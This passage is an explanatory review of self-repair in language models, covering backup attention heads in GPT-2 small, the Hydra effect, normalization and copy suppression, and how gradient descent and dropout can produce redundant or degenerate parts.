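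Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using the locations Yu and colleagues had published. All five models broke down; the perplexity of OLMo-1B, for example, rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73% to 61%, which again shows that such questions can greatly understate the damage.

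Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models with no published super weight locations, removing two of the largest weights from each. They measured no change and concluded that the effect isn't universal. But as they acknowledge, searching by size may have missed any super weights in these models. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in the model's activity, and the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest weight.

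*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that models differ in fragility. It studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of going from left to right. One channel (a position in the list of numbers the model keeps for each token) was up to five times as active as any other. Removing it made the model repeat the same few tokens endlessly, whatever the prompt. Removing the most active channel from Llama-3.1-8B, in which no channel dominates, only slightly reduced accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems.

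Larger parts can be critical too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are critical, and that open models of this type commonly have such experts.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Compensation is easier to study in a narrow task, where researchers can work out what each head contributes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one such task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object.

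Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues found that 26 heads do most of this computation. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, in the tenth and eleventh layers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its score.

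To find which heads affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues took a head's output from a sentence with different names and passed it only to the final logits, leaving the other heads as they were. The three name movers had the largest positive effects. The researchers removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This reduced the correct name's lead by only 5%, although the heads' direct effects suggested that removing them would ruin the model's performance.

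They then repeated the search in the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like the name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had mainly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

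The MLP layers showed a similar pattern in a quicker test. The model still performed well when any one of them except the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the layers after the first were removed together. Removing only one at a time would have made each of these later layers look unimportant, just as single gene knockouts can miss the importance of genes that a double knockout reveals.

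The 26 heads, including the backups, evidently did not account for all the ways the full model responds to damage. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two differed by 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model and on a different task. They used a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Completing each of their 1,209 prompts required a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball).

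In one experiment, researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention heads on each prompt with their output on other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct effect changed on the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first. Replacing a layer's output should lower that logit by at least the layer's own direct effect, because it also deprives later layers of information they may need. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less.

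McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two kinds of change. First, another attention layer sometimes contributed more. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Second, the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less when the attention layer that had been raising it was ablated.

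At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention layer that directly added 1 logit would therefore typically lower the logit by about 0.3. On average, the changes did not fully restore the loss at any layer past the thirteenth.

At layer 23, the response was also very regular. A straight line relating the direct effect of the ablated layer to the later response explained 92% of the variance across prompts. That figure measures how consistent the response was, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly half of the loss, a straight line would explain all of the variance. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, so the most regular compensation in the study involved hardly any new contribution from attention heads.

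The researchers ablated and measured whole attention layers, each of which contains many heads, so the experiment could not separate the effects of individual heads. They also tracked only the top token's logit. A later attention layer might restore only that logit, or it might also replace information that the missing layer would have supplied to other layers. McGrath and colleagues point out that telling these possibilities apart would require more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

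### Removing the backups too

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used combined ablations to study GPT-2 small's backup heads. They used the same name task but set the heads' outputs to zero instead of to averages. On their sentences, the right name led by 2.57 logits in the intact model. The table shows how much of this lead the model lost when they removed a group of heads together, and the loss predicted by adding up the losses from removing each head alone.

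| Heads removed | Lead lost | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two parts, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits. We would expect a positive interaction if each group can cover for the other, though a counterweight can also produce one. Removing a similar number of random heads together did roughly as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

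The 11 heads account for only part of the lead. About half of it, 1.27 logits, remained after the researchers removed all of them, and the model still preferred the right name on 71% of the sentences.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads directly contributed to the lead before and after they removed the name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
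| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The model lost a direct contribution of 2.52 logits, but its lead fell by only 0.28, so changes elsewhere restored about 89% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found 70%, but they removed whole attention layers and used a much wider range of prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The eight backup heads account for only about half of the recovery. Their contribution rose by 1.11 logits, and the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. Those other heads include the two negative name movers, which may have produced some of the gain by lowering the right name's score less, as the MLP layers did in the larger model.

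To test whether the backups' greater contribution helped to preserve the right answer, the researchers removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response did help. The fall was only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had gained, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated for them.

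The backups also seem to respond to partial failure. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' outputs rose at each step, and was 15% above normal once the name movers were off.

### A search for unknown backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that pushed the model towards the right name. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that works without knowing the right answer in advance. Conditional co-ablation starts from a main set of heads and measures the effect of ablating each other head twice, once with the main set in place and once without it. The score is the difference:

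score = size of effect without the main set − size of effect with it

A dormant backup scores high because it matters only when the main set is missing, while a head that matters equally with or without the main set scores zero.

Effect size here is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. Suppose two tokens each had a probability of 50%. If an ablation lowers both logits by 2, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. If it lowers only one logit by 2, the variance is 1.

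With the three name movers as the main set, the researchers ranked the other 141 heads by this score and compared the ranking with the list of eight known backups. The method's recovery score was 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup about 94% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The best standard method for estimating a head's importance from the intact model alone scored 0.665.

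Despite the recovery score of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. Some of the other heads near the top may be real backups that the original list omitted. Holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs reduced the lead by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups.

There is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any serious damage. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in how much removing them reduced the lead, and in overall effect on the output. With the 16 closest matches as the main sets, the recovery score averaged only 0.40.

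The comparison with 0.665 is less impressive because researchers can find the backups in the intact model in other ways. Heads whose outputs were large on the same inputs as the name movers' tended to be backups, and ranking by this alone scored 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the right name scored 0.96, although it requires knowing which name is right. The backups are therefore not completely dormant before the ablation. Conditional co-ablation did better than the first of these rankings in a further test, where removing the top eight heads it identified along with the name movers had an effect closer to that of removing the known backups.

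Nobody has a comparable list of known backups for other models, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight open models with up to 8 billion weights. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Models predict the repeat largely with induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The researchers took each model's four strongest induction heads as the main set and used their method to choose ten more heads. Across the eight models, removing these 14 heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the main set and ten random heads.

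That is weak evidence that the chosen heads were backups. Removing any ten heads that help with the task would probably do more damage than removing ten random ones, even if none were backups. On three of the eight models, removing the heads that did the most damage individually had a larger effect than removing the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing the model's next ten induction heads on only five of the eight.

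Another test measured compensation more directly. The researchers removed four kinds of main set, each on three types of prompt. After each removal, they held the other heads at their original outputs, one at a time, to measure how much each head's response had helped. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with higher scores tended to have helped more, but the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Conditional co-ablation found most of the well-known backups in GPT-2 small, but it is not yet a reliable guide to compensation in general.

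### Where the backups might come from

McGrath and colleagues found that a language model trained without any form of dropout still compensated when parts of it were removed. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Their guess was reasonable, because a network with backups would make fewer errors when dropout switched off some of its parts.

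This shows that a model can develop compensation without dropout. McGrath and colleagues write that it disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to train the same model with and without dropout and compare how much each version recovers after the same ablations.

Without dropout, the backups are harder to explain, because weights that protect against a loss that never happens seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of the network, which would favour robustness, but they stress that this is conjecture. Wang and colleagues doubted that gradient descent would favour perfectly redundant parts. They thought parts were more likely to overlap on one narrow task than on everything the model does, in which case each backup might exist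 because it does some other job.

Ablating a finished model can't settle this, but applying conditional co-ablation to training checkpoints might help. Three of the eight models that Gong and colleagues tested belong to the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers could use these to test whether the backups began to compensate before or after the main heads took over the task.

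## Are the backup parts degenerate, redundant or neither?

Most known mechanisms of self-repair are neither degeneracy nor redundancy, because no other part takes over the missing part's job. Sometimes normalization amplifies what is left in the residual stream, and sometimes a later part that was counteracting the missing one stops doing so. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the main exception, because they take over some of the work. At least some of them are probably degenerate, although the evidence is incomplete.

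### Self-repair on ordinary text

Wang et al. and McGrath et al. found compensation on narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked for it on ordinary text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, usually over a million tokens, and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. In all three families, the models partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads.

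The compensation was noisy. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it could be almost absent on one token and so large on another that the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted how far the logit would fall. No single percentage describes self-repair in general, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that it has a single cause.

### Normalization

Self-repair doesn't always need another head or neuron. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only normalization comes after the last layer's heads. Removing one of these heads still often lowers the logit by less than the head's direct effect.

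The model divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with the size of the numbers in the stream. A head that strongly raises the score of the right answer tends to push the stream in the same direction as other parts, so removing it usually makes those numbers smaller. The scaling factor then falls, and everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the head directly adds 1, and removing the head multiplies everything else by 1.02. The remaining 9 becomes 9.18, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. In general, if S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then

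new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

as long as the replacement output adds nothing and no other part responds.

Normalization also rescales the logits of wrong answers. If the best wrong answer had a logit of 6, it rises to 6.12, so the right answer's lead drops from 4 to 3.06. Without the rescaling, the lead would have dropped to 3. Normalization therefore restores 18% of the lost logit but only 6% of the lost lead, and the lead matters more to which answer the model gives.

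Results also depend on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been helping.

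On average across heads in many layers, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication. They used only the tokens where each head mattered most, and they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% because the raw figures were often extreme. The average would also be 30% if normalization more than made up for the loss on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest.

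### Parts that stop interfering

Anti-erasure is just as indirect. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part that depends on it subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the early part, the later part has nothing to cancel and stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under the usual formula, the other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though the later part is doing less than before.

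McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons at a time. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of one head in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons helped on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

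Attention heads can do the same thing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct "war" more likely. Removing everything L10H7 does except this copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

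This explains why the head seems to work against the right answer in the name task. The name movers predict a name that appeared earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses it. Ablating the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Copy suppression probably also explains much of the recovery that Gong and colleagues found outside the eight known backups.

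Copy suppression is useful in an undamaged model, so it need not have developed as protection against damage. Removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues think the head may have formed to reduce overconfidence or to correct naive copying, but they did not test how it formed. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

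### Heads that take over

The backup name movers behave differently. When the name movers copy a name, their output makes the negative heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less, while the backups attend to it more and copy it to the output.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, a model builds up its prediction gradually, and heads in several layers can do the same task. An earlier part of the model writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first capable head copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is done, which suppresses later heads. Without the first head, that second signal is missing, so a later head copies the name.

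Some evidence supports this. McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output before it reached the later heads, removing only the component that directly raises the right name's logit. Most of the backups hardly changed, so they must have been responding to something else in the name movers' output, which could be a "done" signal. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. The more of one GPT-2 Medium head's output they added back into its input, the less that head contributed.

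In another experiment, the backups received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and they began copying names. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate a "done" signal, because this change is equivalent to removing every head and MLP layer in between. The backups could have been responding to the absence of any of them.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output, but a "done" signal should make them contribute less. Rushing and Nanda's impression was that models don't compensate for losing induction heads or the heads that attend to the previous token. Other tasks, like the name task, need several kinds of head working in sequence. In the name circuit, some heads have to detect the repeated name before others can use that information. A later layer can't easily repeat the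 whole sequence. The hypothesis may therefore explain the backups in the name task but not most self-repair.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that self-repair has one main mechanism. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights by asking whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false version that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried slightly more than half the total effect on the verdict.

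The researchers moved the core's activation along a scale. A dose of +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, then for the true statement, 6 is a dose of +1, 4 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the activation to zero, as many ablation studies do, is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron further than a real false statement would, rather than just removing the evidence that the statement is true.

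At each dose, the researchers measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar small units contributed to the right verdict. Between +1 and −1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, contributing less as the core's signal gets stronger. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on and is a relay, in the study's terms. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

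For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. It therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral, and almost exactly 0 when the core has its opposite value. Across this range the neuron never helps the right answer and only harms it less, but an ordinary ablation would show it "compensating".

The researchers fitted each line using three doses and then measured two more. The typical prediction was off by about 9% of the unit's full range. The same units also responded in versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training did not create the effect.

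They also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them (the third main name mover, five backups and L10H7) followed the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89; the next steepest was −0.13. How strongly a head responded was also closely related to how well its query weights, which help determine where it attends, matched the core's output. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers change where later heads attend.

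### Counterweight or dormant part?

The dose study concludes that apparent compensation is a standing response, present before any ablation, rather than a dormant part switching on when something is missing. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these because it tests only one dose. In the invented example below, both kinds of part add 0.4 when the core's signal is gone.

| Core's signal | Change in a counterweight's contribution | Change in a dormant part's contribution |
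|---|---|---|
| Half as strong again | −0.2 | 0 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Half removed | +0.2 | 0 |
| Fully removed | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The evidence so far favours a graded response. The dose study found straight lines, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups' output grew at each step as they turned the name movers down. No dose in the dose study strengthened the core's normal signal, so the first row of the table is still untested.

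But a negative slope doesn't show whether a part takes over the missing job. Suppose head P's contribution to the right answer rises from 0.1 in the intact model to 0.3 when the core is neutral, and head Q's rises from −0.2 to 0. Both have a slope of −0.2, and both would appear to add 0.2 after an ablation, even though P does more of the job and Q only stops counteracting it.

The backups in GPT-2 small resemble P as a group. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, they already contributed to the right name's lead in the intact model, and contributed about three times as much without the name movers. Removing them from the intact model also lowered the lead, so they were neither pure counterweights nor dormant. The dose study is therefore probably right that the backups' response is a standing one, but it can still be a real takeover.

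The study's main results come from one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the ratio of three counterweights to every relay may not be typical. Of the three GPT-2 heads that didn't follow the line, two barely responded and one had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7. The straight line is an approximation. Slightly curved lines predicted the two extra doses considerably better, and beyond a dose of −1 the responses levelled off. The researchers accept that some part could still do nothing in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

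The dose study also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons it checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible. The dose study replaced the core's activation with other values, some of them larger than normal, so the stream didn't necessarily shrink the way it usually does after a deletion. The study says its 4.5% ceiling doesn't apply to deletions. The percentages are also shares of different quantities, the removed head's direct effect for Rushing and Nanda and a later neuron's response for the dose study.

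### Applying the three tests

Two parts are degenerate only if they compute different things, can do the same job on some inputs, and have different effects on others. Most of the mechanisms don't meet the second condition.

| What responds | Can it do the missing part's job? | Does it have different effects elsewhere? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | No | Not applicable | Neither |
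| Anti-erasure neurons | No, they oppose it | Probably | Neither |
| Negative heads, when name movers are missing | No, they oppose it | Yes | Neither |
| Backup heads, when name movers are missing | Yes | Some evidence | Some are probably degenerate |
| One negative head, when the other is missing | Yes | Unknown | Degenerate or redundant |

The two negative heads in the last row can back up each other, though they don't back up the name movers. When L10H7 suppresses a word, it leaves less of the prediction for L11H10, the negative head in the next layer, to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. Both heads suppress copied words, so this could be the closest thing to redundancy in the circuit. But the researchers analysed only L10H7 in detail across ordinary text, so the two heads may differ in ways nobody has measured.

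The backup heads are the strongest candidates for degeneracy. Four of the eight attended differently from the name movers in the intact model, so they pass the first test more clearly than the other four. The combined ablations showed that all eight pass the second test as a group, but individual backups might not, because most of this evidence comes from removing all eight together.

The third test is the least complete. Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more general text and saw backup heads moving names there too, even when no other head had failed. On some text these heads presumably matter more than they do in the name task, which would count as a different effect. But Rushing and Nanda don't report how often the backup heads move names in general text, or what the main name movers were doing on the same text. If both groups copied the same names there, this would be further evidence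 of overlap, and we would learn little about how the heads differ.

A better test would remove a backup and a name mover separately and compare the damage on many kinds of text. Until someone runs that test, the four backups that attend differently from the name movers seem most likely to be degenerate, and the other four may be closer to redundant.

### Do neurons have one main job?

The third test depends on parts having different roles on different kinds of text, so the number of roles a typical part has matters. Interpretability researchers long thought that most neurons had several unrelated roles, but work from late 2026 disputes this.

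In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

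Even a neuron with one main function often picks up related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron that mainly responds to home repairs might also come to respond to "do it yourself". The two would then overlap on that phrase and differ elsewhere, much like genes A and B in the earlier enzyme example. So neurons with one main function can still be degenerate, but their overlaps should mostly involve related functions.

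In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same output can be useful in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds "John" both to complete the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and to name the writer of a Gospel. If a second neuron added "John" only for the Gospel, the pair would be degenerate, even though each neuron has just one output.

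Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Degenerate neurons could produce this result, but so could neurons that each supply a small, separate share of the answer. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether each remaining neuron can supply what the missing ones did.

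Many neurons are also dispensable on a given token simply because they are barely active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that one mixture-of-experts model had chosen for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same rise in loss. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Large models therefore have more room for overlap, but the counts don't show whether any of those neurons can do each other's jobs.

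These studies concern MLP neurons, so they don't directly show how many jobs a backup head has. Counting a head's jobs from narrow tasks can also mislead. For example, L10H7 lowers the right name's score in the name task, and when a random sequence repeats, it lowers the score of the token that came next the first time. Both are copy suppression, even though they look like separate jobs. Two heads that seem to have different roles on different text might also share one general job, so it is safer to classify them by how removing each one damages the model than by the names researchers give their roles.

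## Can gradient descent produce redundancy without selection?

Gradient descent can produce overlapping parts without selecting among variants, as a network with only two weights can show. Backup heads are harder to explain because a backup has to change its behavior when another part fails, and parts can perform the same function without responding to each other.

### Two paths to one answer

Suppose a network's output is a + b, where a and b are the weights of two separate paths, and the right answer is 1. The squared error is (a + b − 1)², and its slope is the same for both weights. If both start at the same small value, they grow by the same amount at each step and stop at 1/2 each. The two identical paths now do the same job, although training adjusted only one pair of weights and never compared it with another.

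Removing one path leaves an output of 1/2, so the squared error is 1/4. If one path had produced the whole output, removing it would have raised the error to 1, so splitting the output between the paths reduces the error from losing one. But the remaining path still contributes 1/2, as before, so there is no self-repair.

Gradient descent alone produces an equal split only if the weights start equal. Because the two slopes always match, it never changes the gap between the weights, so starting values of 0.2 and 0.3 end at 0.45 and 0.55. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The larger weight loses more, so the gap slowly closes, and both weights end at the same value, slightly below 1/2, wherever they started.

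### Damage during training

Now suppose the training program switches each path off at random half of the time. Both paths are present on a quarter of steps, only a on a quarter, only b on a quarter, and neither on the rest. The average error is

¼ × [(a + b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + 1]

This is lowest when both weights are 2/3. The output is then 4/3 with both paths present and 2/3 with one. Either way it misses by 1/3, for a squared error of 1/9. The intact network is less accurate than before, but losing one path no longer increases its error.

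A selectionist procedure would favour the same weights if it used the same test. It might generate thousands of random pairs of weights, score each pair by its average error under random damage, keep the best, and make slightly varied copies of them. The table shows how some pairs would score.

| Weights | Error when intact | Average error under damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 |
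| 2/3 and 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

No pair scores better than 2/3 and 2/3, so gradient descent and selection should both end up near it. Without damage, the first two pairs tie, so selection, like gradient descent, wouldn't favour sharing. In this example, then, the damage produces the tolerance, and nobody could tell from the finished weights which method had produced them.

### Dropout and the theory of sex

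Researchers call this kind of training "dropout". Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues used it to stop networks from fitting chance patterns in their training data, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They switched off a random half of the hidden units for each training example. The best published result for a standard network on a test of handwritten digits had been 160 errors. Dropout, together with a limit on the size of the weights, cut this to about 130, and randomly deleting a fifth of the input pixels as well cut it to about 110.

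"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" (Srivastava et al., 2014) argues that ordinary training lets a unit rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. On this account, a unit trained with dropout has to be useful in many combinations, because any other unit may be randomly removed during training.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) say in *Dropout* that the method was motivated partly by a theory of sexual reproduction. Sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, but it also favours genes that work well with many other genes, and these may serve a population better in the long run. The 2012 paper describes the benefit as achieving a function "in multiple alternative ways", each needing only a few genes that are adapted to each other, which is very close to degeneracy.

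Despite the analogy with evolution, dropout isn't a form of selection. Dropout can reduce a network of n units to any of 2^n smaller networks. Each training step draws one of these at random, computes its gradient by backpropagation, and updates weights that the networks share. Training doesn't compare the networks in this large repertoire or keep the best ones. Dropout is therefore an example of instructive learning that encourages parts to overlap in function.

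Srivastava and colleagues didn't expect the overlapping parts to be copies. They argued that making many copies of each unit would be a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. For example, the earlier check-bit network could lose any one of its four parts without losing information, while the network with a copied part could not. The two-path network can't show this advantage because it has only one number to protect.

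Standard dropout may also give less protection than the two-path example suggests. After training, researchers usually multiply the weights by the probability of keeping a unit, because more units are active than during training. This would reduce both weights from 2/3 to 1/3, so the intact network would output 2/3. Losing a path would reduce the output to 1/3, for a squared error of 4/9, which is worse than the 1/4 without dropout. Larger networks may behave differently, but training with dropout doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate ablation.

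The amount of damage matters too. If training keeps each path with probability p, the average error without rescaling is

(p(a + b) − 1)² + p(1 − p)(a² + b²)

The second term penalizes large weights, as weight decay does. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes the general result that dropout in linear regression is equivalent to weight decay with a separate strength for each input. The best weight for each of the two paths is 1/(1 + p), which is 2/3 when p is 1/2 and falls towards 1/2 as damage becomes rare.

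### Copies without damage

Networks can duplicate what they have learned even without dropout. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, 2021) trained image classifiers, then removed all but a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, with no retraining. One classifier, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, had 512 neurons in this layer. About 100 of them, chosen at random, were enough to classify almost all of its training images correctly.

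The researchers call a group of this size a clone, so this layer contained about five clones. The neurons within a clone can differ, but any two clones carry nearly the same information. The small differences between clones behave like independent noise, so using several clones improves accuracy in the same way as averaging several measurements.

These networks tolerated a lot of damage without self-repair. Only the final scores come after the last hidden layer, so the surviving neurons couldn't respond to the loss. A classifier also tolerates damage better than the two-path network because it only needs to give the right category the highest score, so halving every score wouldn't change its answer.

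Clones appeared only when training used weight decay and continued until the network made almost no errors on its training data. In one network, the full layer reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the clones caught up over the next 20. The need for weight decay fits the two-path example, where weight decay evens out the paths' shares, though this may not be the only reason clones need it.

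The researchers also trained networks with up to 8,192 neurons in the last layer on ImageNet, a much harder dataset. Even the widest network misclassified about 8% of its training images, and it had no clones. Language models are probably more like this case, because no model can predict ordinary text almost perfectly. Doimo and colleagues show that gradient descent can produce redundancy, but their clones probably don't explain the backup heads.

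Noise in training can even make individual neurons nearly identical. Training programs usually estimate the slope of the error from a small random batch of examples, so each step is partly random. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same slopes, and they stay identical. If they are almost identical, the random differences between their slopes are also small, and shrink as the neurons become more alike.

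This kind of noise tends to close the gap between two neurons. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies it by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so over many steps the gap almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even though the average factor per step is 1.05.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, with a single gap θ, the gap collapses if

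L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0

L is the error and D is the strength of the noise, so L″(0) and D″(0) measure how sharply each curves upwards when the gap between the two neurons is zero. Noise can keep the neurons identical even when L″(0) is negative, meaning that the error would fall if they became different. The same process can draw all of a neuron's weights to zero, which removes the neuron instead of copying it.

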